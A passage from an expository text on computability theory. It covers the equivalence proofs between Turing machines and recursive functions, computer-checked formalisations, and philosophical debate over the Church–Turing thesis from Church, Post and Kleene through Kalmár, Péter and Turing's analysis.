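In state 1 nothing changes, so a machine that has halted stays as it is.

The last step is to pack the three numbers into one. Carneiro (2018), in *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions*, numbers the pair (a, b) as b² + a if a is smaller than b, and as a² + a + b otherwise. This gives every pair its own number and uses every number once. Packing L and R first, and then the state with the result, turns the five rows of the table into 2401, 100, 169, 3136 and 3250. The computation is now a sequence of five numbers, and a single primitive recursive function takes each number to the next.

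Let C(x, t) be the number that encodes the machine's situation after t steps on input x. C(x, 0) describes x + 1 strokes with the head on the leftmost, so L is 0 and R is 2 to the power x + 1, minus 1. C(x, t + 1) comes from C(x, t) by the function for one step, so C is defined by primitive recursion. The output is found by searching for the least t for which the state in C(x, t) is the halting state, then unpacking L and R, counting the 1s in their binary digits, and subtracting one. For the input 2, the search gives t = 4, the count is four, and the output is 3. If the machine never halts, the search never ends. Every function that a Turing machine computes is therefore recursive. Machines with more symbols need only a larger base than 2.

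### Kleene's normal form

The translation from Turing machines to recursive definitions uses unbounded search only once. A recursive definition may contain many unbounded searches, some inside others, but if we turn it into a Turing machine and translate the machine back, we get an equivalent definition with only one.

Kleene's normal form theorem is a stronger version of this. It gives a single primitive recursive function U and a single primitive recursive relation T for all recursive functions together. For each recursive function f there is a number e such that, for every x,

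f(x) = U(μy T(e, x, y))

The number e encodes a program for f, and y encodes a complete record of a run, from the input to the halt. For the stroke-adding machine on input 2, the record is the list 2401, 100, 169, 3136, 3250, which Church's method of prime exponents turns into a single, very large number. T(e, x, y) holds if the list starts with the right number for the input x, each entry follows from the one before by the program e, and only the last entry has the halting state. Checking a given list against these conditions requires no unbounded search. U computes the output from the last entry.

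Because e, the program's code, is an ordinary input to T, it must be a number that arithmetic operations can decode. Instruction tables are finite lists of numbers, so the prime-exponent method works for them too.

Carneiro's version replaces the record with a limit. A primitive recursive function takes a program, an input and a number k, and returns the program's output if the calculation succeeds within the limit k, or a failure mark otherwise. A search finds the least k that avoids failure, and the output for that k is the value. In both versions, the search only has to find how long the calculation takes. Even Ackermann's function needs only this one search. No computable limit can replace the search for every program and input, since such a limit would solve the halting problem.

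### Who proved the equivalences

Church's 1936 paper used a slightly different definition of "recursive", which Gödel had given in 1934 lectures after a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand. A function was recursive if each of its values could be derived from a finite set of equations by substitution. Kleene proved in 1936 that every such function comes from two primitive recursive functions and one search, and in 1938 he extended the theory to partial functions. Church and Kleene also proved in 1936 papers that the recursive functions are the same as the lambda-definable functions.

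Turing learned of Church's proposal while preparing his own paper for publication. He added an appendix outlining a proof that his machines and the lambda calculus give the same sequences, and he published a fuller treatment in 1937. He showed that a machine can print the values of any lambda-definable function and that any function whose values a machine can print is recursive. Kleene had already shown that every recursive function is lambda-definable, so all three definitions cover the same functions.

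Seiller examines exactly what these papers prove and finds small gaps between the results. Turing's machine prints the values f(0), f(1), f(2), … as rows of 1s with a 0 after each row, so the theorem covers only functions that have a value for every input. Kleene's numerals are shifted by one, so that the expression for 1 stands for 0. These gaps are easy to close, and Seiller doesn't doubt the theorem, but no single one of these papers proves that the models compute the same functions in the modern sense, with partial functions and a common way of writing numbers.

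In 1936, independently of Turing, Post published a model in which a worker moves along a row of boxes, marking them or erasing the marks according to a finite list of directions. Post expected the model to be equivalent to recursiveness but did not prove it then. The textbook by Boolos, Burgess and Jeffrey uses machines with cells that are either blank or marked, which derive from this paper.

Other models followed. Markov introduced what he called normal algorithms around 1951. Such an algorithm is an ordered list of replacement rules. At each step one takes the earliest rule that fits anywhere in the string and applies it at the leftmost place where it fits. The following three rules turn a binary number into a row of that many letters *a*:

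1. Replace a0 by 0aa.
2. Replace 1 by 0a.
3. Delete 0.

The binary number 11 becomes 0a1, then 0a0a, 00aaa, 0aaa, and finally aaa, which represents three. The Latvian mathematician Vilnis Detlovs proved in the 1950s that normal algorithms compute exactly the partial recursive functions. In the early 1960s Joachim Lambek, Marvin Minsky, and the pair John Shepherdson and Howard Sturgis described register machines of the kind used in the proof above, and showed that they also compute exactly these functions.

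### What an equivalence proof gives

Because the models define the same class of functions, a theorem about that class doesn't depend on the model. Church's and Turing's results on the decision problem, for example, rule out the same methods. A mathematician can also choose whichever model suits a proof. Recursive functions are convenient for showing that something is computable, and Turing machines are often better for showing that something isn't, because a logical formula or a set of tiles can describe their steps.

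The proofs also give a method for translating programs between models. Anyone can convert a Turing machine's table into a recursive definition of the function it computes, or a recursive definition into a table, without knowing what the program is for. Xu and colleagues compare their translation from recursive functions to Turing machines to "a small, verified compiler".

The equivalence also gives a *universal program*. In Kleene's formula, U(μy T(e, x, y)) is a recursive function of e and x together, so a single Turing machine computes it. Given the code e of any other machine, this one can compute whatever that machine computes. Turing had already built such a machine directly in 1936. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a textbook by Wolfgang Schwarz, presents the construction in a way that is easier to follow. It encodes the instruction "in state q₀, on a stroke, erase it, move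 right and go to state q₁" as the row 1 11 1 11 11, where the groups of strokes stand, in order, for q₀, a stroke, a blank, "right" and q₁.

The universal machine's tape has the other machine's code on the left, a small work area in the middle, and a copy of the other machine's tape on the right, with every second cell free for a marker that shows where its head is. To simulate a step, the universal machine:

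1. copies the marked symbol into the work area, next to the current state;
2. looks through the code for the instruction that begins with this state and symbol;
3. makes the change on the copied tape and moves the marker;
4. writes the new state in the work area.

If no instruction matches, the simulated machine has halted, and the universal machine erases everything except the copied tape. A universal machine's table is finite and fixed, although the machines it simulates can have tables of any size.

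### What it leaves open

An equivalence proof compares formal models only with one another, not with the informal notion of an effective procedure. It therefore can't rule out that all the models miss the same procedures. For example, Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie proved in 1967 that register programs in which the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before it starts compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. These two models are built differently, yet both leave out Ackermann's function, which is computable. Equivalence proofs don't settle how far agreement among many models counts as evidence for the Church–Turing thesis.

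The translation also need not preserve the steps of a calculation or their number. The stroke-adding machine moves right in one step. The arithmetical version of that step halves R, and the definition of halving works up through every number below R. For a row of a hundred strokes, R is 2¹⁰⁰ − 1, so following the definition literally would take more than 10³⁰ stages. Other definitions of halving take fewer stages, but the equivalence proof doesn't require them.

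Translation also makes it hard to recognise what a method does. In Kleene's normal form, Euclid's division method and his subtraction method have the same U, the same T and the same search, and differ only in the number e. The proof was meant to establish that a program and its translation have the same outputs, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether a reader can still find the remainders in the translation.

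### Computer-checked proofs

Proofs of equivalence are long, and authors usually leave out much of the routine detail. In his 1937 paper, Turing wrote of one machine that "No attempt is being made to give a formal proof" that it works as described. Schwarz's textbook includes a multiplication machine that fails in certain edge cases, with an exercise to find the bug. Such details suit a *proof assistant*, a program in which people write definitions and proofs in a formal language and which checks every step.

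*Mechanised Computability Theory* (Norrish, 2011) gives a machine-checked proof, in the system HOL4, that the lambda calculus and the recursive functions have the same power. Going from recursive functions to the lambda calculus is supposed to be the easy direction, but partial functions complicate it. A lambda expression can discard an argument without evaluating it, whereas a recursive function built by composition has no value if any of its parts has none. Norrish's expressions therefore force each part to finish before the next one starts.

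In the other direction, Norrish codes lambda expressions as numbers and shows that replacing a variable by an expression is primitive recursive on the codes. Primitive recursion goes down only by 1 at a time, but the parts of an expression have codes much smaller than the code of the whole. Norrish therefore has functions return long lists of earlier results, each list coded as a single number, so that the next stage can pick the result it needs. Norrish calls it folklore that this works, and carries out the construction. The proof uses search only once, so it also establishes a form of Kleene's theorem.

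Norrish thought formalising Turing machines a "daunting prospect". Xu and colleagues did it in Isabelle/HOL, where they checked the translations from recursive functions to register machines and from there to Turing machines. They also defined a recursive function that simulates any Turing machine, and translated it into a universal machine. The halting problem took about 1,500 lines of proof, the register machines and their translation about 4,600, the recursive functions 2,800, and the universal machine 10,000. They conclude that no one would want to formalise the universal machine too many times.

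During this work, Xu and colleagues found an inconsistency in the textbook they were following, which had been through several editions. In its third chapter, a machine that halts with its head or its strokes in the wrong position computes no value. In the eighth, the function that simulates machines keeps running such a machine until the tape is in the right form. Xu and colleagues describe a two-state machine for which the chapters give different results. Started on a single stroke, its head steps left, comes back, passes over the stroke and halts on the blank to the right. The machine has no output under the third chapter's definition, but under the eighth's the simulation runs for another step, the head returns to the stroke, and the output is 0. The equivalence theorem still holds, because either convention works if used consistently.

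Carneiro did the same kind of work in Lean in 2018, starting from recursive functions, and reached a universal function, Kleene's theorem and the halting problem in about 3,300 lines. One obstacle was defining a function whose value is f(a) if n is 0 and g(a) otherwise. The usual definition, by primitive recursion on n, evaluates f(a) first even when n is not 0. If f(a) has no value, the result has none, even when g(a) does. Carneiro instead used n to choose between the codes of f and g, which are just numbers, and then applied the universal function to the chosen code.

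Carneiro left the equivalence with Turing machines for later. Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, now contains a proof that a Turing machine can evaluate every partial recursive function. For a time this proof had a gap. According to the note on a later Mathlib change, the simulating machine had an infinite set of states, and the change added a proof that finitely many are enough. The number of states must be finite because a machine with infinitely many could count the strokes of its input by changing state and have the answer for each input in its table. It could then compute any function, including those that no algorithm computes.

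In Coq, now called Rocq, much of the work has gone into chains of translations. Carneiro reports that Yannick Forster and Dominique Larchey-Wendling connected Turing machines to register machines and to Diophantine equations, so their chain leads to Hilbert's tenth problem. *Formalising a Turing-Complete Choreographic Language in Coq* (2021) shows that a language for describing how several processes exchange messages can implement all of Kleene's partial recursive functions. Such a proof for a new language needs only one model of known power for comparison.

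More recent work covers other systems and models. *Proof-Producing Translation of Functional Programs into a Time & Space Reasonable Model* (2025) deals with translation that respects running time and memory, which the classical equivalence proofs ignore. Two works from 2026 use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. *How to Verify a Turing Machine with Dafny* (2026) is about checking that a machine does its job, and *The Formalization of two Computational Models in Dafny* (2026) covers both Turing machines and the lambda calculus. But these developments don't share definitions. *CSLib* (2026), which presents a new Lean library for computer science, notes that many models have no formalisation at all, and that those already formalised are mostly in isolated repositories. One of the library's main goals is to bring these together.

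*On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (November 2026) gave Lean proofs of all its theorems about how small a universal machine can be if every step must be possible to undo. Its formal model reproduces the step counts of the test runs that Kenichi Morita distributes with nine earlier machines, except for the machine with 13 states and 7 symbols. Morita's test gives 1,073 steps for that machine and recomputing it gives 1,173, so one digit in Morita's count is probably wrong.

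Lean can check that the theorems follow from the definitions, but a person still has to judge whether the formal definition of "universal" matches what people mean by the word. The paper prints its definitions in full so that readers can compare them with Morita's. It also notes that the theorems provide a partial check, because some prove that universal machines of one size exist and others prove that universal machines of another size do not, all using the same definition. If every machine met that definition, or none did, some of these theorems would be false.

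## The view that the thesis is a well-tested hypothesis

A proof assistant cannot check whether the recursive functions are exactly the effectively calculable ones, because effective calculability has no formal definition. Many logicians have concluded the Church–Turing thesis needs evidence, much as a scientific hypothesis does. On this view, people adopt the thesis, look for exceptions, and trust it because nobody has found one.

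### From definition to hypothesis

The idea came out of work on the lambda calculus, which Church had devised as part of a new system of logic. Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, recalls that at first nobody guessed how much the calculus could express. In 1932 Kleene was Church's doctoral student at Princeton, and one of his early tasks was to find a lambda expression that subtracts 1. This is hard because a numeral can only repeat an operation, which seems to allow counting up but not down. The solution came to Kleene in a dentist's office. He repeated an operation that turns a triple of numbers (a, b, c) into (b, c, c + 1). Starting from (1, 1, 1), it gives (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 5). From the second repetition on, the first number is one less than the number of repetitions. Church told Kleene that he had just about convinced himself that no such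 expression existed.

Church and Kleene kept thinking of calculable functions, and Kleene kept finding lambda expressions for them. Church then proposed that every effectively calculable function is lambda-definable. Kleene tried to refute this with a diagonal argument, but he quickly saw that the argument needed an effective list of the expressions that always give a value, and that no such list exists. He became a supporter of the proposal "overnight".

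Gödel, who came to Princeton in the autumn of 1933, rejected Church's proposal to identify effective calculability with lambda-definability. According to a letter from Church to Kleene, he regarded it as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church replied that if Gödel would propose any definition that seemed even partially satisfactory, he would undertake to prove that lambda-definability included it. Gödel defined recursiveness in lectures in 1934, and Church and Kleene proved it equivalent to lambda-definability, as Church had offered to do, but Gödel was not persuaded. He wrote in 1965 that at the time of the lectures he was "not at all convinced" that his definition covered all possible recursions. Kleene thought that Gödel accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's analysis of how people calculate.

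Church nevertheless published the identification as a definition, and offered his arguments as a justification "so far as positive justification can ever be obtained" for matching a formal definition to an intuitive notion. Post (1936) objected to the definition in *Finite Combinatory Processes* and explained how he hoped to confirm the working hypothesis. He planned to describe wider and wider kinds of step-by-step process and show that each reduces to his simple model of a worker marking boxes. If this succeeded, he wrote, the hypothesis would become "not so much" a definition or an axiom as "a natural law". The law would be about people, since Post saw the unsolvability results as a discovery about the limits of "the mathematicizing power of Homo Sapiens". He thought only such a law could turn theorems about particular formal systems into conclusions about all methods of solving problems.

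Church objected in a 1937 review that effectiveness in the ordinary sense has no exact definition, and that Post's working hypothesis therefore has no exact meaning. The objection is fair for borderline cases, but people can still test a vague claim on clear ones. For example, Ackermann's function is clearly calculable, even without an exact definition of "calculable", and it is not primitive recursive, so the primitive recursive functions do not include every calculable function.

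Kleene in effect took Post's side. He labelled the claim "Thesis I" in 1943 and named it "Church's thesis" in his 1952 textbook. He wrote there that nobody can prove it, because the original notion is vague, and that "we require evidence", which he then collected.

### Functions and operations

Every effectively calculable function that anyone has examined has turned out to be computable. Turing gave many examples in 1936, showing that machines can print the digits of π and *e*, of every real solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, and of the zeros of the Bessel functions, which physicists use to describe the vibrations of a drum.

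A long list of examples is weaker evidence than it looks. In 1925, a survey of familiar functions would have supported the claim that every calculable function is primitive recursive, because it would have missed Ackermann's function.

Kleene's survey also covered ways of making new calculable functions out of old ones. Each known way has a counterpart for Turing machines. For example, people who can calculate f and g can calculate f(g(x)), and there is a standard method for joining a machine for g to a machine for f. Such operations are stronger evidence for the thesis than individual functions, because each one covers every function that people could make with it. The primitive recursive functions fail this test, because the diagonal argument produces a calculable function outside their class. Applying the same argument to the partial recursive functions produces only another partial recursive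 function.

But Kleene could examine only the operations that people knew. Turing's student Robin Gandy, who accepted the thesis, conceded that "some genius" might one day establish "an entirely new sort of calculation". In 2008 the computer scientists Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich pointed out that Newton's mechanics had survived for much longer than the seventy-odd years since Church's proposal before physicists found it inadequate.

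### Church's step-by-step argument

Church also had an argument meant to cover all methods at once, including those nobody had thought of. Gandy named it the "step-by-step" argument. Church supposed that people calculate a function F inside some system of symbolic logic, in which they derive theorems from axioms by fixed rules. The system contains an expression f for the function, and for every m and n, the equation "f(m) = n" is a theorem exactly when F(m) is n.

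To calculate F(3), a person can go through the theorems one after another until an equation beginning "f(3) =" turns up, and then read off the other side. Church's proof that F is recursive follows the same plan:

1. Give each formula of the system a code number.
2. Define a recursive function that lists the code numbers of all the theorems.
3. Given m, search this list for the first theorem of the form "f(m) = n".
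4. Extract n from its code number.

Line 3 is an unbounded search, and lines 1 and 4 are routine. Line 2 works only if applying a rule of the logic is a recursive operation. Church observed that the rules must be effectively calculable for the logic to be of any use, because people have to be able to check proofs. He wrote that he would "interpret this to mean" that the rules are recursive.

But this is what he needed to show. Suppose that people can calculate some function g by rote and that g is not recursive. We could then add a rule to a system of logic that, for any number n, allows one to write "f(n) = " followed by the value of g(n). People could apply the rule by rote, and the system would calculate a function that is not recursive. Church's argument excludes such a system only through his interpretation of "effectively calculable". The logician Wilfried Sieg called this step the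 argument's "stumbling block" and described the reasoning as "semi-circular". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers "semi-circular" too harsh, because Church never appealed to his own thesis to justify the step, but it agrees that he gave no compelling reason for it.

Still, the argument makes the thesis easier to test. If every step of a calculation is recursive, the whole calculation is recursive, however long or ingenious it is. A counterexample would therefore have to contain a step that people can carry out by rote but that no recursive function can reproduce. Known systems contain no such step. For example, Church noted that in the system of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, the relation between a formula and its immediate consequences is recursive.

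Church used this point in a 1937 letter to the Polish logician Józef Pepis, who hoped to construct a calculable function that is not recursive. Church replied that such a function would require a principle of logic that no one had ever used in a proof. The principle would also have to be so strange that applying it was not a recursive operation, and Church said he would want to examine very carefully any claim that people could apply it effectively. Gandy's genius may still appear, but would have to find a principle of this kind.

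### Agreement among the models

The best-known evidence for the thesis is that independent attempts to define calculability lead to the same class of functions. In 1936, before he knew of Turing's machines, Church cited the agreement between lambda-definability and recursiveness as support for his thesis. Kleene later added Turing machines, two kinds of system devised by Post, and a definition by Gödel, and later authors added register machines and Markov's normal algorithms. Gandy called this the argument "by confluence".

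The logician Georg Kreisel challenged this view in 1965 by asking, "What excludes the case of a systematic error?" A proof that two models are equivalent doesn't exclude it, because both may be too narrow. For example, primitive recursion computes the same functions as programs in which the number of times each loop runs is fixed before it starts, but both miss some computable functions.

Whether the models' agreement is evidence for the thesis depends on how likely it would be if the thesis were false. If several people copy a telephone number from the same misprinted page, their agreement is no evidence that the number is correct. The models of the 1930s were not all independent. Church, Kleene and Gödel were in contact at Princeton, and Kleene says that Post's work, though independent of Turing's, was not independent of theirs. Turing reached his definition without knowing of the Princeton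 work.

The models came from different ideas, which matters more than who knew whom. Turing started from a clerk writing on paper, and Gödel from equations. Church designed the lambda calculus to clarify the notation for functions in a system of logic, and he doubted that it could subtract 1. Nobody had adjusted it to fit a prior opinion about which functions are calculable. This makes a shared mistake less likely, but all the models work in separate steps, with finitely many kinds of symbol, according to a fixed, finite program. If an effective procedure could lack one of these features, all the models might be wrong together. Their agreement cannot exclude that, so the case for these features has to come from an analysis of what people do when they calculate.

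Attempts to extend the models provide a further test. Giving a Turing machine more tapes or heads does not let it compute any new functions. Neither does letting it toss coins, as long as it gives the correct answer with a high enough probability, say at least two thirds. An ordinary machine can simulate the coin-tossing machine for n steps on every sequence of n tosses, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, until more than half of the sequences of some length lead to the same answer. That answer must be correct, because the wrong answers together have a probability of at most one third.

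Gödel pointed to a similar stability in logic. Stronger systems of logic prove more theorems, so provability depends on the system. But he observed in 1936 that moving to stronger systems of higher types does not make more functions calculable. In 1946 he said that Turing's notion provided the first "absolute" definition of an interesting epistemological notion, meaning a definition that does not depend on the choice of formalism.

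*The Generic Model of Computation* (Dershowitz 2012) gives a theorem about extensions in general. It calls a model of computation "maximal" if adding any further function to those it computes produces a set that no effective model can simulate. The partial recursive functions form the only maximal model, apart from models that differ only in the names of the objects they work on. This explains why extensions keep failing, but the theorem relies on a formal definition of an effective model, so it cannot by itself show that the informal notion has the same limit.

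Some people have also concluded too much from the agreement among the models. In 1980 the computer scientist Allen Newell treated it as evidence about all possible machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fallacy, because the models were analyses of what a person can do by rote. A physical device might in principle do something that no rote worker could, and the agreement has no bearing on whether such a device exists.

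### Notations that contain the answer

All these comparisons depend on encodings. We can say that a machine computes a function of numbers only after we settle which strings stand for which numbers. A perverse choice of encoding, like the star in front of pairs with a shared divisor, can build the answer into the notation.

Suppose we number all the programs and write each number in decimal with one extra digit at the end. The extra digit is 1 if the program with that number halts when started on a blank tape, and 0 if it never halts. The numeral for 12 is then 121 if program 12 halts and 120 if it doesn't. Now let h(n) be 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. No program computes h in ordinary notation, but in the new notation a trivial machine can compute it by running to the end of the numeral, reading the last digit, and writing the new numeral for 1 or 0. Those are the only two numerals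 it ever has to write, so they can be part of its table.

One could respond that the answers are already built into the notation, since no one could write these numerals without first solving the halting problem. But to exclude such notations, it seems that we must require people to be able to convert ordinary numerals into them by an effective procedure, which is the informal notion that the machines were supposed to replace.

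Church and Post both dealt with the matter briefly in 1936. Church required that the relation between a number and the expression for it be "effectively determinable", which he took to mean "recursive", as he had for the rules of logic. Post imagined an outside agency that presents each problem to the worker as a pattern of marked boxes. To make the account more self-contained, he required a process in his own model that starts from a row of n strokes and writes out the nth problem. No such process can write out the numerals with the extra digit, because it would solve the halting problem.

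In *Acceptable Notation* (1982), the philosopher Stewart Shapiro started from the fact that people and machines calculate with marks, never with numbers themselves. He showed that very few functions are computable in every notation. Even adding 1 is excluded, because the only functions that qualify are those that, with finitely many exceptions, either always have the same value or always return their input.

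Whether a machine can add 1 also separates good notations from bad ones. If a machine could go from each numeral with the extra digit to the next, it could start from the numeral for 0, take n steps and read the last digit to find out whether program n halts. So no machine can count in this notation. Conversely, take any notation that gives each number one numeral and in which some machine can count. To translate an ordinary numeral for n, a machine starts from the new numeral for 0 and counts up n times. To translate back, it counts up from the new numeral for 0 until it reaches the one it was given, keeping track of the number of steps. Machines can therefore translate in both directions, so the same functions are computable in the two notations.

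This gives an exact test, since "a machine can count in it" refers only to strings. In *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability* (2007), the philosopher Michael Rescorla accepts the thesis but denies that Turing's work explains what "computable" means for functions of numbers. To find out which function a machine computes, we must correlate its symbols with numbers. We must also require that the correlation itself be computable, because otherwise a machine could count as computing an uncomputable function. An analysis of computability that relies on this requirement is circular. On this view, Shapiro's test picks out the right notations, but we chose that test because we already know which notations people can calculate with.

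Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defended Turing's analysis in *Deviant Encodings and Turing's Analysis of Computability* (2010). Rescorla replied in 2012 that their solution did not succeed. One point in Turing's favour is that his 1936 machines start on a blank tape. A machine that printed h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on, as 0s and 1s in that order, would have no input in which someone could hide the answers. But the order matters, and putting the programs in order still requires counting them.

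Boker and Dershowitz (2022), in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, compare models of computation that work on different kinds of object. They allow any translation into the natural numbers that gives different objects different numbers and preserves the objects' structure, and they report that the choice among these translations cannot affect the result. They also note that, once translations are allowed, one model may compute strictly more functions than another without being more powerful. Even by their strict standard, recursion with unbounded search is still more powerful than primitive recursion.

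According to Dershowitz, a model must build each object in exactly one way from a few basic operations. The natural numbers, for example, come from 0 and "add 1", so 3 is what we get by adding 1 to 0 three times. Apart from the input, a computation may start only with these building operations and others that people can program from them. The extra digit violates this rule because it amounts to an additional table with infinitely many entries. Requiring that each object have only one construction closes another loophole. Suppose that for each n, two expressions, aₙ and bₙ, stood for the same object if program n halts and for different objects if it doesn't. A machine that could compare objects would then solve the halting problem.

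These answers reduce the circularity but don't remove it. Someone still has to judge that 0 and "add 1" are operations people can carry out by rote, but hardly anyone doubts that. How much the remaining circularity matters depends on the purpose of the thesis. If the thesis is supposed to explain what "calculable" means in terms of Turing machines, then using the informal notion of calculability to choose the notation is a serious fault. It is less serious for those who treat the thesis as a hypothesis, because they never claimed to do without the informal notion. They need to recognise clear cases of it, and a notation in which nobody can count is clearly a bad one.

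### Kalmár and Péter

Two Hungarian logicians, László Kalmár and Rózsa Péter, challenged the thesis at a 1957 colloquium on constructivity in mathematics in Amsterdam. Their talks, printed in 1959, are among the few published criticisms of the thesis. Logicians have widely accepted it, as Szabó (2017) points out in *Kalmár's Argument Against the Plausibility of Church's Thesis*.

Kalmár did not claim to refute the thesis. On the first page of his paper, reproduced in Ádám and Dömösi's *Kalmár László* (1986), he explained that nobody can prove or disprove it in the exact mathematical sense, because one of its two notions is used without an exact definition. Like Post, he thought it risky to present the thesis as a definition, because someone might later define a function whose values people could obviously calculate but which is not "effectively calculable" in Church's sense.

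Kalmár wanted to show that the thesis has implausible consequences, and his argument is easiest to follow for the halting problem. Let s(n) be the number of steps that program n takes before it halts, or 0 if it never halts. This function is not computable. Kalmár's method for calculating a function of this kind is to run the program step by step while looking for a proof "by any correct means" that it will never halt. The answer is the number of steps if the program halts, or 0 if the search finds a proof.

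If this is an effective procedure and the thesis is true, the method must fail for some n. Program n then never halts, but no correct proof of this exists. Kalmár found that very odd. If no correct proof can settle whether program n halts, then it doesn't halt, because if it did, people could prove it by running the program. So the thesis seems to imply that we know the answer to a question that no one can settle.

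The puzzle disappears because the thesis implies that such an n exists without identifying it. To identify it, we would have to know that no proof can settle whether a particular program halts. But a correct proof of that would also prove that the program never halts, which would settle the question.

The American logician Elliott Mendelson replied to Kalmár and Péter in *On some recent criticism of Church's thesis* (1963). The main difficulty with Kalmár's method is that it is not an effective procedure in the usual sense. The instruction "look for a proof by any correct means" doesn't specify the next step, and finding proofs is the standard example of work that takes ingenuity. We can make the instruction exact by naming a formal system, such as a standard version of set theory, and searching through its proofs, but the method is then a program. For some n, the program never halts and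 the system doesn't prove that it never halts. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem and needs no new explanation.

Péter's objection concerns the half of the thesis that most people consider obvious, that every recursive function is effectively calculable. A function defined by unbounded search has a value for every input only if, for every x, there exists a y at which the search ends. Péter asked what "there exists" means here. A classical mathematician may prove that such a y exists by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that it doesn't, which gives no idea of how long the search will take. Constructive mathematicians accept that something exists only when there is a method for finding it, so to them a function defined in this way may not be calculable. But if we read "there exists" constructively, the definition requires a method for finding y from x. That method is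 an effectively calculable function, and the definition is then circular, because recursive functions were supposed to make the notion of effective calculability exact. Szabó (2021), in *Péter on Church's Thesis, Constructivity and Computers*, notes that Heyting later raised a similar worry about circularity.

Church had foreseen this in 1936. In a footnote, he let readers who insisted on a constructive proof read the existence claim constructively and decide for themselves what counted as constructive. Mendelson defended the classical reading. On his view, a function is effectively calculable if some procedure always leads to its value, even if no one can prove constructively that the procedure always ends. A person who follows the instructions will still reach the answer without such a proof.

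No definition could give Péter everything she might want. Kleene remarked in 1936 that the definition of a recursive function provides no constructive way to find out whether a set of equations defines one. He added that any adequate definition must have this limitation, since otherwise the diagonal argument would produce a calculable function that the definition had left out. Péter herself conceded that it was unclear what difference the choice between the two readings makes in practice. Every recursive function then known belonged to one of the special kinds, such as the primitive recursive functions and Ackermann's, whose calculation obviously ends.

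## The view that the informal notion was exact and Turing analysed it

Kleene thought that nobody could prove the Church–Turing thesis because "effectively calculable" was a vague notion. Gödel came to believe that the notion had been exact all along. On his view, logicians before 1936 saw the concept of a mechanical procedure unclearly, and Turing "brought us to the right perspective" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). According to the logician Hao Wang, Gödel compared this to seeing an animal first from far away and then close up. He also said that nobody who understood the question and knew Turing's definition could choose a different concept.

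If the concept was exact, logicians can examine it directly by asking what a person does when calculating by rote, as Turing (1936) did in section 9 of his paper. They don't have to collect functions and wait for a counterexample.

### The person who calculates

In 1936 a "computer" was a person, and many people calculated for a living. Turing's argument is about an idealised version of such a person. Shagrir explains in *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines* that this person has as much time and paper as the work takes and never makes a mistake.

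Shagrir also explains why logicians cared about what people can compute. They would not have accepted a device as solving the decision problem if it told valid formulas from invalid ones in a way that no person could follow, even in principle, because Hilbert and Ackermann wanted a procedure that people could carry out. Formal systems likewise exist to let people check proofs by rote, and a proof that only such a device could check would not serve that purpose.

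### Turing's conditions

The person in Turing's analysis writes on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book, with one symbol in each square. People often use both dimensions of the page, for example when they write one number under another. Turing thought they could always avoid this, so he replaced the page with a tape, a single row of squares.

The person uses finitely many symbols because, Turing argued, nobody could tell apart all the symbols in an infinite collection. In a footnote, he treated a symbol as a patch of ink inside a square and defined the distance between two symbols by how much ink one has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. Any infinite collection of such patches contains pairs that are as close together as one likes.

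This restriction matters little, because people can write a row of symbols instead of a new one, as they do with the 1 and the 7 in 17. But they can't recognise long rows at a glance. Turing's example is that people can't tell a row of sixteen nines from a row of fifteen without counting. He therefore assumed a limit, B, on the number of squares that the person can observe at once. To see more, the person has to look again.

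A second limit, L, applies to shifts of attention. Each newly observed square must lie within L squares of one that the person was observing just before. This seems to rule out jumping back many pages to a numbered theorem, as readers of mathematics often do. Turing replied that a reader can recognise the number at a glance only if it is short. To find "Theorem 157767733443477", a reader would have to compare the numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking them off in pencil. The jump is then a long series of small steps, which a machine can also take.

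Turing also assumed that only finitely many of the person's "states of mind" matter to the work. Column addition needs two, one for carrying 1 and one for carrying nothing. Someone who adds 358 and 467 writes 5 in the units column and carries 1. In the next column the person sees 5 and 6 and writes 2, but would have written 1 with nothing to carry. The state of mind is whatever makes this difference. Turing gave the same reason for finiteness as he did for symbols, that if there were infinitely many, some would be so close that the person would confuse them. A person who needs to remember more can write it on the tape.

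Finally, Turing split the work into operations so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In each operation, the person either changes the symbol on one observed square or stops observing one square and observes another instead. Both kinds of operation may also include a change in state of mind. The present state of mind and the observed symbols together determine the operation and the next state of mind.

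That last condition serves the same purpose as the usual requirement that an effective method demand no ingenuity. Devising the method may have taken great ingenuity, but the person carrying it out never has to decide anything.

### Why a finite table is enough

Suppose the person has n relevant states of mind, uses s symbols (counting the blank as one), and observes B squares at a time. Each square can hold any of the s symbols, so there are s^B possible views, and at most n × s^B combinations of a view with a state of mind. With 10 states, 10 symbols and 3 squares, this comes to 10 × 10³, or 10,000. A table with one row for each combination, giving the operation and the next state of mind, describes everything the person will do in the calculation. In the addition example, under one row, a person who has 1 to carry and sees 5 and 6 would write 2 and carry 1 again.

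The person may have far more in mind than the table contains, such as an understanding of why carrying works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this makes no difference to the argument. However rich a state of mind is, the person in it responds to each of finitely many views in one fixed way, and the table lists those responses. The table's size does not matter either. A person with a million states of mind who could see twenty squares at once and use a hundred symbols would need up to 10⁴⁶ rows, which is too many to write out but still finite.

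The person's table is nearly a Turing machine's table. The only differences are that the person sees B squares instead of one and can shift attention by up to L squares. Turing described a machine with these abilities and one state for each state of mind, then remarked that such machines "do not differ very essentially" from his ordinary ones.

An ordinary machine can do the same work by reading one square at a time. Suppose the person is in state q and sees three adjacent squares that hold 4, 0 and 7. The machine starts on the left square in state q, reads the 4, moves right and enters a state that means "q, and the first symbol was 4". There it reads the 0, moves right and enters a state that means "q, and the first two symbols were 4 and 0". When it reads the 7, it can pick out the row of the table. It then moves to the square it has to change, writes the new symbol, and moves to the next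 group of squares.

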